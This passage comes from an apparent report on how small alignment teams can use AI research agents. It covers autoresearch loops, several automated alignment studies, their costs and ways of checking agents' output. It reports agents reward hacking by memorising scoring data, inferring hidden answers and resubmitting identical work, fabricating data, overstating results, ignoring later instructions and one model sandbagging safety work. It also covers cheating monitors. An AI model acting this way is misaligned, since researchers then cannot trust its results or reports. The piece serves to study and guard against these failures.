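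Whether this is right depends on σ. In Kwa's table, if σ is 0.5, a team that writes eight times as much code spends only 17% of its time on coding, and another programmer would add little. If σ is 2, it spends 83% of its time on coding, and cutting implementation staff would be a mistake. Kwa suggests that Anthropic measure how its researchers' time has shifted. A small team can do the same by comparing a few weeks of time logs with its habits before it had agents. If the share of time spent on coding has dropped sharply, Africa's advice probably applies.

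### Can cheap experiments replace judgement?

The opposing view is that a team can make up for weak judgement by trying more things. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) argues that agents running many cheap experiments might find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have guessed, and might succeed in directions that such a researcher would have abandoned. The bottleneck would move from having good ideas to testing them properly. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic adds that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are good at that.

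The most direct evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They started 30 runs of their research agents from ideas written by experienced safety researchers, and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets of runs reached similar scores. However, before the agents began, people had already done the category C work of picking the alignment failures and the benchmarks that measured them. The result suggests that volume can replace human direction once a problem has a good score, but it does not test Africa's claim about formalisation. Africa also reports the view that brute force can partly replace intuition in machine-learning experiments, though less so in theory, where it is hard to check whether someone has abstracted a problem in the right way.

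Models' research judgement is improving, but unevenly. Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' Claude Code sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest a next step. An automatic judge that was shown how each session ended rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. A model like this is useful as a second opinion for someone who is stuck, but a good researcher who always followed its suggestions would do worse.

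Choosing between whole projects seems to be harder for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Human experts' accuracy was estimated at 77%.

The human figure overstates the experts' judgement, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality. When researchers first scored the proposals on their own, they agreed with one another just 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, and nobody knows which of the proposals would have led to better research. This makes Africa's advice hard to follow, because a funder who wants to back people with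 good taste has to recognise it, and experienced researchers often disagree about which of two proposals is better.

Small teams have more to gain if Africa is right, since coming up with a good question costs nothing. If brute force works, the advantage goes to whoever can run the most experiments, usually a laboratory. But brute force is inexpensive on small models. Chen and colleagues' agents tried roughly 150 methods on a single alignment failure, training for about half an hour on one processor for each method, or about 75 processor-hours in total. A team with a well-defined score and a question that can be studied on small models could afford that in 2026.

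## Agents that run the whole experimental loop

Chen and colleagues' agents could try 150 methods on one alignment failure because nobody had to start or direct each attempt. They worked in an autoresearch loop, where people mainly choose the score beforehand and examine the top-scoring methods afterwards. This arrangement takes more work off a small alignment team than any other, but the team needs a question with a suitable score.

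### How the loop works

A simple and well-known version comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. It starts with a script that trains a language model, and an agent repeats four steps:

1. It changes the script.
2. It trains the model for five minutes.
3. It checks how well the model predicts text that was not in the training data.
4. It keeps the change if the score improved and restores the old script if not.

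Red Hat (2026), a software company, left an agent running this loop for 24 hours. The agent ran 198 experiments, kept 29 of its changes and improved the score by 2.3%.

The score has to be quick to compute because the agent uses each result to choose its next attempt. An agent can finish nearly a hundred five-minute runs in a night, but only two three-hour runs. Extra processors allow more attempts at once, but the agent can't use the result of one to plan another that is running at the same time.

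The score also has to be hard to game, because the loop keeps whatever scores best, even when the score is wrong. Some of the error is luck. If 150 methods are equally good and each measurement is noisy, the highest score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner will look like a discovery when it is no better than the rest.

Reward hacking is another source of error. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports an example from outside alignment, in which agents in identical loops built software for detecting and segmenting Quran recitations. One agent kept its solutions general even when this lowered its score, while another went as far as memorising the rows of data that determined the score. Each agent behaved the same way in all its runs. A team that looked only at the final score would have preferred the agent that cheated.

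Held-out data is the main defence against cheating, and penalties can help too. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives agents ten hours on one processor to train a model for a given test. If an automatic judge detects that an agent trained on the test questions or swapped in a different model, the agent gets the untrained model's score.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied such a loop to an open alignment problem (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, April 2026). People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and their feedback will then contain mistakes they can't see. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak model label the training data for a stronger one. The stronger model might copy the weak model's mistakes, or it might use what it learned in earlier training to do better.

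The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. EleutherAI's *Weak to strong* explains that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, including its flaws, has a PGR of 0.

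Wen and colleagues used two open models from Alibaba, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a total of 800 agent-hours over five days and reached 0.97. The agents cost about $18,000, including the processors, or $22 per agent-hour.

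Each agent had its own workspace and could read the others' findings and code. A separate server held the correct answers and returned only a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR of almost three times the human baseline. A fixed sequence of steps also made the results worse, because agents that planned their own work tended to try an idea in a small test before starting a full run.

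People could still understand the methods. One, which reached a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the labels its teacher was most confident about, then on all of them. Another, which reached 0.75, kept only the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the student already grouped similar texts. Wen and colleagues say checking such ideas took them far less time than coming up with them would have.

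The agents also tried to game the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, and some worked out a few hidden answers from changes in the score. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours.

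Anthropic reports that the team disqualified the entries it caught. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, which in effect let them tune their methods on the test data, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The transfer tests are better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied the agents' best method to mathematics and coding, changing only its settings. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding result was still about double that of the human-tuned methods. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding, where it relied on an ability that the student mostly lacked.

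The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The method needs the untrained model to have fairly clear preferences between replies, and on Anthropic's data these were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking the model for its preferences was too simple. Nobody knows whether the method with a PGR of 0.97 would have done better. Until someone finds a version that works on a large model, the study is stronger evidence that agents can search well than that they have found something useful.

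### Ten alignment failures

Four months later, Chen and colleagues tried the approach on problems closer to everyday alignment work. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each, they picked an open model with two to seven billion parameters that had a lot of room to improve.

Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code against the paper and the rules. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger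 model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

The score combined three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which rewards methods that improve results on every benchmark. If a method closes 40%, 40% and 5% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 28%, but the geometric mean is 20%. If it makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its score is zero.

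The agents needed several benchmarks because, with only one, they could too easily find a method that worked on that benchmark but not on others. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise a single test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other prompt-injection tests, it closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

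With the full set of benchmarks, the top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to draw out bad behaviour from another. Petri is the cleanest of these tests because Chen and colleagues never used it to choose anything, whereas they used the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to test further.

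On sycophancy, however, the best method in the main run closed only 26.4% of the gap. The models' scores for following detailed instructions also fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, so the methods passed the capability check. But if the true effect were zero and the ten measurements were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a more cautiously worded version of the paper, says only that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

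A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, they imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to write down a training method, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

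As the previous section described, starting the agents from these human ideas did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues also gave five agents working on jailbreaks a different human idea each. The search was broader at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and the final scores were no better. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that different starting points helped a great deal. One likely reason for the difference is that Chen and colleagues' agents all began with a survey of published methods, so they already had plenty of human ideas. The experiment shows only that one more idea from an experienced researcher added little to what the agents had learned from the literature, not that human ideas don't matter.

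### Would people have done as well with as many attempts?

In both studies the agents had many more attempts than the people, so the results can't show that agents are better researchers. If Wen and colleagues' two researchers worked eight-hour days for the whole week, they spent 112 hours on the problem, compared with the agents' 800. They spent that time tuning four published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The labour costs were closer than the hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, 112 hours would cost $16,800, not counting processor time.

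Chen and colleagues' comparison is even less equal because their researchers never saw a score. The researchers contributed about four untested ideas for each failure, while the agents tried roughly 150 and learned from each result. Even in the 6.4 hours it took to overtake the best human idea, five agents could have trained up to 64 models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and don't treat the results as a direct comparison. They also point out that taking the best of 150 noisy scores makes the agents look better than they are.

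Starting from human ideas didn't help, which suggests that the number of attempts mattered more than who had the idea. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question. They differed mainly in their refinements, which a researcher would expect to improve with repeated testing.

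A fair comparison would give researchers the same processors and the same number of scored attempts as the agents, with enough time to use them. I expect experienced people would then do much better, but they would also cost far more. The comparison matters little to a three-person team, which would not run 150 attempts by hand anyway.

### One processor and 12 hours

*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) shows what a tiny team can do. Skye and Eam gave GPT-6.1 Sol a server with one RTX PRO 6000, a graphics processor also used in workstations, and asked it to make a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B safer. Someone had deliberately removed that version's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

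Over 12 hours, the agent wrote example conversations, fine-tuned the model on them, checked the score and tried again. Each attempt started from the same stripped model, so the agent could use what it had learned from earlier attempts but couldn't build on the models it had already trained. It could test its attempts as often as it liked on 338 development questions. It trained the candidate it finally chose on 1,098 distinct conversations, and Skye and Eam reserved another 337 questions for testing that candidate.

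| On the held-out questions | Official Gemma | Stripped model | After the agent's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined safety score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |
| Replies that gave harmful help | 3.9% | 70.9% | 0.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 2.3% | 0% | 7.2% |

The final model gave harmful help less often than Google's official release, but it refused more harmless requests. Skye and Eam had required that a candidate's rate of such refusals be no more than five points above the stripped model's. The final model met this limit on the development questions but exceeded it on the held-out ones. The separate rule was useful because the model's combined score was still much higher than the official model's and did not reveal this failure.

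The held-out questions came from the same two public test sets as the development questions, so they are a fairly weak check. Chen and colleagues had separate teams of agents optimise one refusal benchmark at a time, including one of the two that Skye and Eam used. On the tests that each winner had not seen, the average change was close to zero. Skye and Eam's model might do no better on an unfamiliar set of harmful requests. Restoring behaviour that somebody has removed is also probably easier than fixing a failure that survived a company's own safety training. Still, two people completed a whole cycle of safety research in half a day without having to write the training examples themselves.

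### What a loop costs

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960. About 75 hours of training would add $300, assuming the processor costs $4 an hour. A complete search on one failure would then cost roughly $1,260, close to the $1,200 cost of a researcher's eight-hour day. The real cost would be higher, because this total leaves out the literature survey, monitors, evaluations and audits.

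Wen and colleagues' $18,000 is a more serious expense. It would pay for 120 hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour, or about nine weeks of a $100,000 salary. A small team could afford it once for an important question, but probably not every month.

These comparisons leave out the work of preparing the loop. Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their tests difficult to game, and the agents still found ways to game them. Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 examples and 25 model replies by hand for every benchmark they considered. For a team that builds its own loop, this preparation could easily cost more than the agents, so it makes sense to start with a problem that someone else has already prepared.

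A team may also need fewer than 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different places on the leaderboard for prompt injection, where lower scores are safer. The untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle scored 2.5 and the winner scored 2.1. On deception, the winner did no better than a method near the middle. If this pattern is general, a laboratory that can afford ten times as many attempts may not end up with a much safer model. Chen and colleagues present this as an open question because they looked at only two failures.

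### From a fellowship to independent teams

Both of the larger studies came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which outside researchers work with Anthropic's own. The fellows' projects resemble those of a small alignment team in some ways. One paper has five authors and the other has three, the main experiments use small open models, and the code is public.

Independent teams could not repeat other parts of this work. Wen and colleagues had access to Anthropic's production training system. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early, unreleased checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the checkpoint to 65% on their alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. This is the best evidence so far that such loops work on large models.

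Outsiders have used the released tools but do not appear to have reproduced either study's main result. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) included a task based on Wen and colleagues' environment in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta and several universities, and ran agents on it using GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.2. They wanted to collect examples of cheating, so their runs don't show whether other agents would reach 0.97. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that, in one of Arcadia Impact's own loops, a researcher who knew the task well missed that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric.

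An independent rerun of Wen and colleagues' experiment would be valuable, and a well-funded small team could afford it at $18,000 or less. The rerun should include a dataset that neither the agents nor the original researchers have used.

### Turning a question into a score

If loops work this well on problems with a score, alignment researchers have reason to look for more such problems. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls them "number-go-up" tasks. Examples include making a model resist jailbreaks and finding a flaw deliberately hidden in a model. Because anyone can check the result, researchers can give these tasks even to an AI system they do not fully trust, and spend their own time deciding which dangers to study and explaining surprising results.

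frmsaul proposes collecting many such tasks into one large benchmark, AISafetyResearchBench. It was only a proposal in November 2026, and there are no results from it. If somebody builds it, small teams could see which models are good at which kinds of safety research before paying for them. It could also reveal models that deliberately do such work badly, which frmsaul says OpenAI has already caught GPT-6 Astra doing.

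*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in one narrow area, interpretability work using a sparse autoencoder, a feature-finding tool of the kind Goodfire gave its agent Scribe. In each of 20 tasks, the agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and had to find the best matching feature among 131,072. It wrote short texts, saw which features responded and submitted one feature.

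The best of ten agents scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for reference features chosen by experts. The agents were almost as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right concept, with a top score of 92.9 against 98.9. They did much worse on steering, which tests whether strengthening a feature makes the model write about the concept. Their best steering score was 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' features. The agents could measure how features responded while searching but could not try steering, which probably explains part of the difference. Kimi K3, a model with public weights, came first, though its lead over Claude Opus 5 was too small to mean much. For this kind of work, an open model would serve a small team just as well as a closed one.

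Agents are not yet good at designing the scores themselves. Li and colleagues asked an agent to build benchmarks for testing other research agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the benchmark the agent built alone, so that benchmark was too easy to measure further progress. When a person told the agent in one sentence to test how well models judge replies to peer reviewers, the score was 83.1. With a detailed plan and a selection of source material, it fell to 65.9. Specific advice on how to measure something helped more than a general idea of what to measure. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the unaided agent had chosen a different subject, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact scores.

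Some alignment questions may never have a good score for agents to optimise. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. Each attempt would also be slow if the failure appeared only after days of work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could mislead people on questions they find hard to judge.

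Even when a score exists, optimising it may not answer the researchers' question. The two fellows in the invented experiment want to know whether ordinary conversations keep a model honest when it trains on insecure code. They could ask a loop to find the training mixture that produces the fewest deceptive answers. The loop would keep the number of insecure examples fixed and check that the model still answers ordinary questions. By the next morning they might have a mixture that works very well, but they would still need the comparison runs without conversations to learn why it works.

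## The work of checking what agents produce

If the two fellows let a loop search overnight for the best training mixture, in the morning they have a promising score and about a hundred runs that neither of them wrote or watched. They have to check whether the score is real before they build on it, which reduces the time the agents saved them.

### Ten hours saved, six spent checking

Someone who gets an analysis script from an agent has to reconstruct logic they would already understand if they had written it themselves. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing 200 lines this way takes more focused effort than writing them. The paper gives no timings, and the claim is surely false for a plotting script whose output is easy to judge by eye. It is more plausible for scoring code, where a mistake can change the result without causing a crash. *Integrating AI Coding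 Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) describes agents writing thousands of lines of working code in minutes, and a person needing days or weeks to be convinced that the code is right.

Checking reduces the time an agent saves. In an invented example, one of the fellows would need 12 hours to build and run an evaluation by hand but only 2 hours to direct an agent to do it, a saving of 10 hours. The fellow then spends 6 hours reading the scoring code, going through the models' replies and rerunning a few conditions, which cuts the saving to 4 hours. The job has taken 8 hours instead of 12, a speedup of 1.5. Without counting the checking, the fellow would have reported a speedup of 6.

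An agent that needed only one hour of direction would raise the net saving from 4 hours to 5, while halving the checking time would raise it to 7. Checking also limits delegation, because a fellow with 12 hours a week for careful checking can accept only two such jobs a week, however many agents are running. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise states that review capacity does not grow just because agents can produce more code.

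Whether the 6-hour check is worthwhile depends on how much work a mistake would waste. Suppose the evaluation has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, the check would find three quarters of such flaws, and a missed flaw would waste 60 hours of later work. The check then saves 0.2 × 0.75 × 60 = 9 hours on average, more than the 6 it takes. If a missed flaw would waste only 10 hours, the check saves 1.5 hours on average, and a quick look would be better. So a team can reasonably skim the results of a first trial but insist on a full check before a long series of experiments.

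The chance of a flaw is hard to estimate because agents' mistakes often look like results. At Goodfire, some agents that could not get a dataset made up synthetic data and plotted the trend they expected. Others wrote up a mostly negative result by emphasising the one input in a hundred that worked. In *Human guided agentic research*, from June 2026, a safety researcher reports that they and several colleagues already have trouble managing a handful of agents and sometimes fail to notice reward hacking.

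Making analyses easier to run also removes an old safeguard. *Outrunning your headlights* points out that when an analysis took work to set up, people had to ask whether it made sense. Now a researcher can accept an agent's suggestion without understanding it, just to see what comes out. In *The machine in the lab*, Meiklejohn describes where this can lead. Working alone on software to recognise a band's songs during concerts, Meiklejohn estimated that an agent had reduced weeks of programming to hours, but later discarded both of the polished research notebooks it had helped produce. The main claim of one had failed on held-out data. In the other, the first implementation used a rule for dividing up recordings that had been explicitly rejected earlier in the notebook.

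### What Arcadia Impact found in its logs

The best evidence from a small alignment team comes from Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which examines logs from the team's own autoresearch loops. In each run, four to six Claude agents receive a task and a description of the scoring. They submit findings, each with a hypothesis and a result. A separate system scores every submission on a held-out metric and posts the score to a leaderboard, and the agents can read one another's work. A run lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions. At five minutes each, reading 200 of them would take nearly 17 hours, longer than the run. Reading also gets harder as the run goes on, because the agents' descriptions drift into jargon that outsiders can't follow.

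To avoid reading everything, the team uses check-ins. It copies an agent's conversation partway through a run and asks the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently without a competition or leaderboard. Another model compares the answers and the agent's behaviour with what the researcher wanted, and gives a score from 0 (the agent is optimising only for the measurement) to 100 (it is pursuing the intended outcome).

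In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing item from the others. They were scored on the model's accuracy on held-out data, provided the model stayed coherent. The researcher, who knew the task well, judged that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work, and the leaderboard showed steady improvement. But through the check-ins, the team found that one agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor, and another had dismissed the public metric as uninformative and was optimising the held-out one directly. A third had decided that differences in the held-out score were mostly noise, and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping one would score well by chance. When asked about this, it said it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

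This gaming did not ruin the run, and the team considers it minor. But the researcher had missed it, and the team suspects that people who already have an idea of how a run went will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

Another task had no objective measure of success. Agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers were picking up its opinions by talking to it. Language models scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had found that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 the next, so they all eventually resubmitted identical drafts in the hope of a higher score.

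The team tried three times to stop the agents from resubmitting. When it asked for new ideas, they made slightly larger edits to the wording, saw no gain and went back to resubmitting. When it changed the scoring weights, they worked out that half the score now came from a simulated debate, ran their own debates and concluded that these were noisy too. Finally, it gave them a draft that a human researcher had been writing, but they submitted it, saw a low score and dropped it. The team's explanation is that the agents put their original instruction, to maximise the score, ahead of everything they were told later.

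A rerun with a different Claude model and no interventions went much the same way, and the researcher dismissed it entirely. This time the human judgement was too harsh, because one agent had restarted without its earlier conversation and begun collecting real data from an online forum for alignment research. It went back to trying to raise its score once it lost first place.

Three tasks can't show how often such things happen, and the blog-post task may have encouraged bad behaviour by fixing the conclusion in advance, as the team acknowledges. Check-ins are also weak evidence on their own, because an agent can lie and the question about competition may prompt a particular answer. The submissions are better evidence, and in both runs they confirmed what the agents had said. The remaining run, on a different problem, was the most successful. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately,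 so they set themselves harder tests and did better research.

### The case that automated research will mislead people

Arcadia Impact could still work out what had happened in its runs. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue that automated research could produce a convincing but false case that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

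The first premise is that researchers can't measure alignment directly, because nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests or small models with deliberately planted faults, and judge how much these reveal about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, because they have no clear criteria for success and people get them wrong in systematic ways.

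The second premise is that reviewers will find agents' errors harder to spot than people's. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the errors that remain are the ones people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher rarely would, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test", which reveals the test to the model being examined. The MATS fellow caught Claude making nearly the same mistake in its "blind" reviews. Reviewers also face more pressure to read quickly as agents produce more.

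The third premise is that many results may share one flaw. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same assumption about how models behave, with a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. Agents built on the same model share training data and tendencies, so their results are more likely to be wrong together. Arcadia Impact's reruns, which settled on the same strategies and failures, are some evidence for this.

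In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* argues that alignment may not get this chance, because a company could release a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. A crux for the paper is therefore whether alignment researchers can find safe tasks that give fairly direct feedback.

The second premise is the weakest. Nobody has yet compared how many errors remain after careful review in agents' research and in people's, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that agents' work *could* be worse. They also think people still make most of the important judgements at this stage, such as whether a result applies outside the experiment. A small team rarely decides whether a company should release a model, but its work may be among the ten papers, so it should state the assumptions behind its results.

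Chen and colleagues reply that some alignment work avoids the problem. They call it comparatively safe to automate fixes for well-characterised failures such as sycophancy, because the fixes are judged by an objective benchmark rather than a fallible human. Their results partly support this, since their best methods also did well on tests that the agents never saw. However, somebody still had to choose the benchmarks and judge that they measured sycophancy, and Chen and colleagues concede that the benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. Their argument is convincing about whether a method raises certain scores, but not about whether the resulting model is safe.

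*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a 2025 essay by Joe Carlsmith, offers a more hopeful response. Agents that are good at experiments could do a huge amount of work to test and improve the methods people use to evaluate research. If this succeeds, people might be able to check the harder kinds of research by the time agents do them.

### Specific direction and imperfect monitors

A team can reduce the need for checking by giving better instructions. Li and colleagues found that their agent built harder benchmarks from a detailed plan than from a one-sentence brief, and that advice during a run also helped. When the agent was writing tasks about bugs that silently make training worse, it got stuck after five rounds with tasks that were too easy. Li and colleagues split the run in two and gave one branch three practical instructions, such as using complete files instead of excerpts.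 A model that took no part in the run then scored 48.8 out of 100 on that branch's tasks, compared with 83.8 on tasks from the branch that continued without advice. This was a single run, and the study measured how hard the benchmarks were, not how long they took to check. Still, an hour spent on a precise plan may well save more than an hour of checking.

Automatic reviewers caught some faults that the scores did not reveal. In one version of a benchmark, the answers had leaked into files that the test-takers could read. In another, the agent had cited a textbook chapter but saved only a university's home page.

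Finding cheating in a long log is harder. For the same study, Li and colleagues built HackBench from 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research, all of which contained reward hacking. In 41 transcripts the agent itself had cheated, and in the other 128 a model had inserted the cheating into a real transcript and altered the later output to match. A typical transcript had more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which was a hack. The task was to read the transcript and identify the commands that were hacks.

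Claude Opus 5 did best of the eight models. On average, it found 73% of the hacked commands in a transcript, and 70% of the commands it flagged were real hacks. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 64.9. Only one other model scored above 53. Newer models may do better. Because every transcript contained a hack, the benchmark can't measure how often a monitor would flag an agent that hadn't hacked anything.

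A monitor like this can help a small team decide what to read first, but a clean report from it is only weak evidence that the agent didn't cheat. Published counts of cheating have the same limitation. Chen and colleagues' count of 39 cheating attempts came from Claude Opus 4.8, which located only 55% of the hacked commands on HackBench. Noticing that an attempt involved cheating is easier than finding the exact command, but 39 is still probably an undercount.

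### Safeguards a small team can afford

A team should keep one set of held-out data that no agent can reach, and use it once, after choosing the final method. Arcadia Impact's agents could game the held-out metric by submitting repeatedly, because they saw a new score each time. The fellows could write 50 extra questions, store them on a machine the agents cannot access, and test only the winning model on them. If that model won by luck, it will probably score lower on the new questions.

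Instructions against cheating take little effort to add, and they should be in the original brief. In Li and colleagues' early trials, agents rarely cheated when the task explicitly prohibited it, but Arcadia Impact's agents ignored a similar instruction given partway through a run.

Writing down the question, the measure and the rules for excluding runs before seeing any results takes little effort. *Preregister Experiments with AI Agents*, a presentation at ICML 2026, argues for doing this in experiments on AI agents. Chen and colleagues required the agents themselves to describe each method before seeing its results.

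Reading raw outputs takes longer but catches faults that no one thought to test for. A random sample of 25 examples, about as many as Chen and colleagues read for each benchmark, has a 93% chance of including a fault that affects 10% of examples, but only a 40% chance of including one that affects 2%. Such a sample would almost certainly have included the widespread fault that most of the scoring agents missed in *Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty*. The reader still has to recognise the fault, so it helps to read the examples before the agent's explanation of them. One researcher who replied to *Human guided agentic research* asks agents to report only the data, because their interpretations tend to generalise from a single finding.

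Simple baselines can test whether a score works. The fellows could score the original model and a fake model that answers "I don't know" to everything. If the fake model gets the highest honesty score, the score is flawed. This test takes minutes. Such checks should be scripted wherever possible. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* recommends scripts over prompts because a script does the same thing every time.

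To check an important result, a new agent can repeat the experiment from the written description without seeing the original code. This also shows whether the description is clear enough to follow. The second agent should preferably use another company's model, since switching from one Claude model to another did not prevent the same failures in Arcadia Impact's blog-post task. Goodfire once had GPT-5 read the transcripts of an experiment by Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5 found an error in the code. The team can repeat only part of an experiment. In the fellows' 32-run sweep, repeating the two most extreme mixtures with a new seed would add one processor-hour to the original 16.

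Checking a finished paper can also be inexpensive. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks a paper's claims against earlier research and, where possible, by running the code. It cost an average of $3.20 per paper in model use, and $14.40 in total for papers where it completed an experiment. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) recommends publishing the logs and code along with the paper. In its tests, automated research systems favoured experiments with strong results on the test data, which a reader can't detect from the final paper alone.

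*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites evidence that people check AI output more when checking takes less effort or when they can see the consequences of a mistake, though most of that research looked at single suggestions rather than long agent runs. A simple page that shows 25 random conversations each morning may therefore do more good than a thorough procedure that researchers skip when they are tired.

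### Few reviewers who know the whole project

A laboratory has more people and tools for checking results than a small team does. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change. But laboratories also have more to check, and human review still became a bottleneck at Anthropic. If a laboratory group has ten times as many reviewers as a small team and its agents produce ten times as many results, each reviewer has just as much to read.

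In a team of three, the person who reads the results usually also chose the question and looked at the training data. That person can notice that a graph doesn't address that question, which a reviewer who sees only a code change might miss. A small team can also decide to run fewer agents, because no other group is waiting for its code.

The disadvantage of a small team is that it lacks independent readers. Arcadia Impact's researcher knew the synthetic-concepts task well and still misjudged the run, so knowing the whole project does not protect someone from seeing what they expect. A small team is probably better placed than a laboratory to notice that an experiment has drifted from its purpose, but worse placed to catch gaming or a mistake that everyone on the team shares. Two small teams could partly make up for this by spending an afternoon reviewing each other's work before either publishes,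 reading the raw outputs before they hear what the result is supposed to be.

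## How much large laboratories gain

A small team catches up with a large laboratory in relative terms only if it gains more from agents than the laboratory does. Anthropic and OpenAI both released figures on their gains in 2026, but most of these describe how fast the companies build better models, and few cover alignment research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

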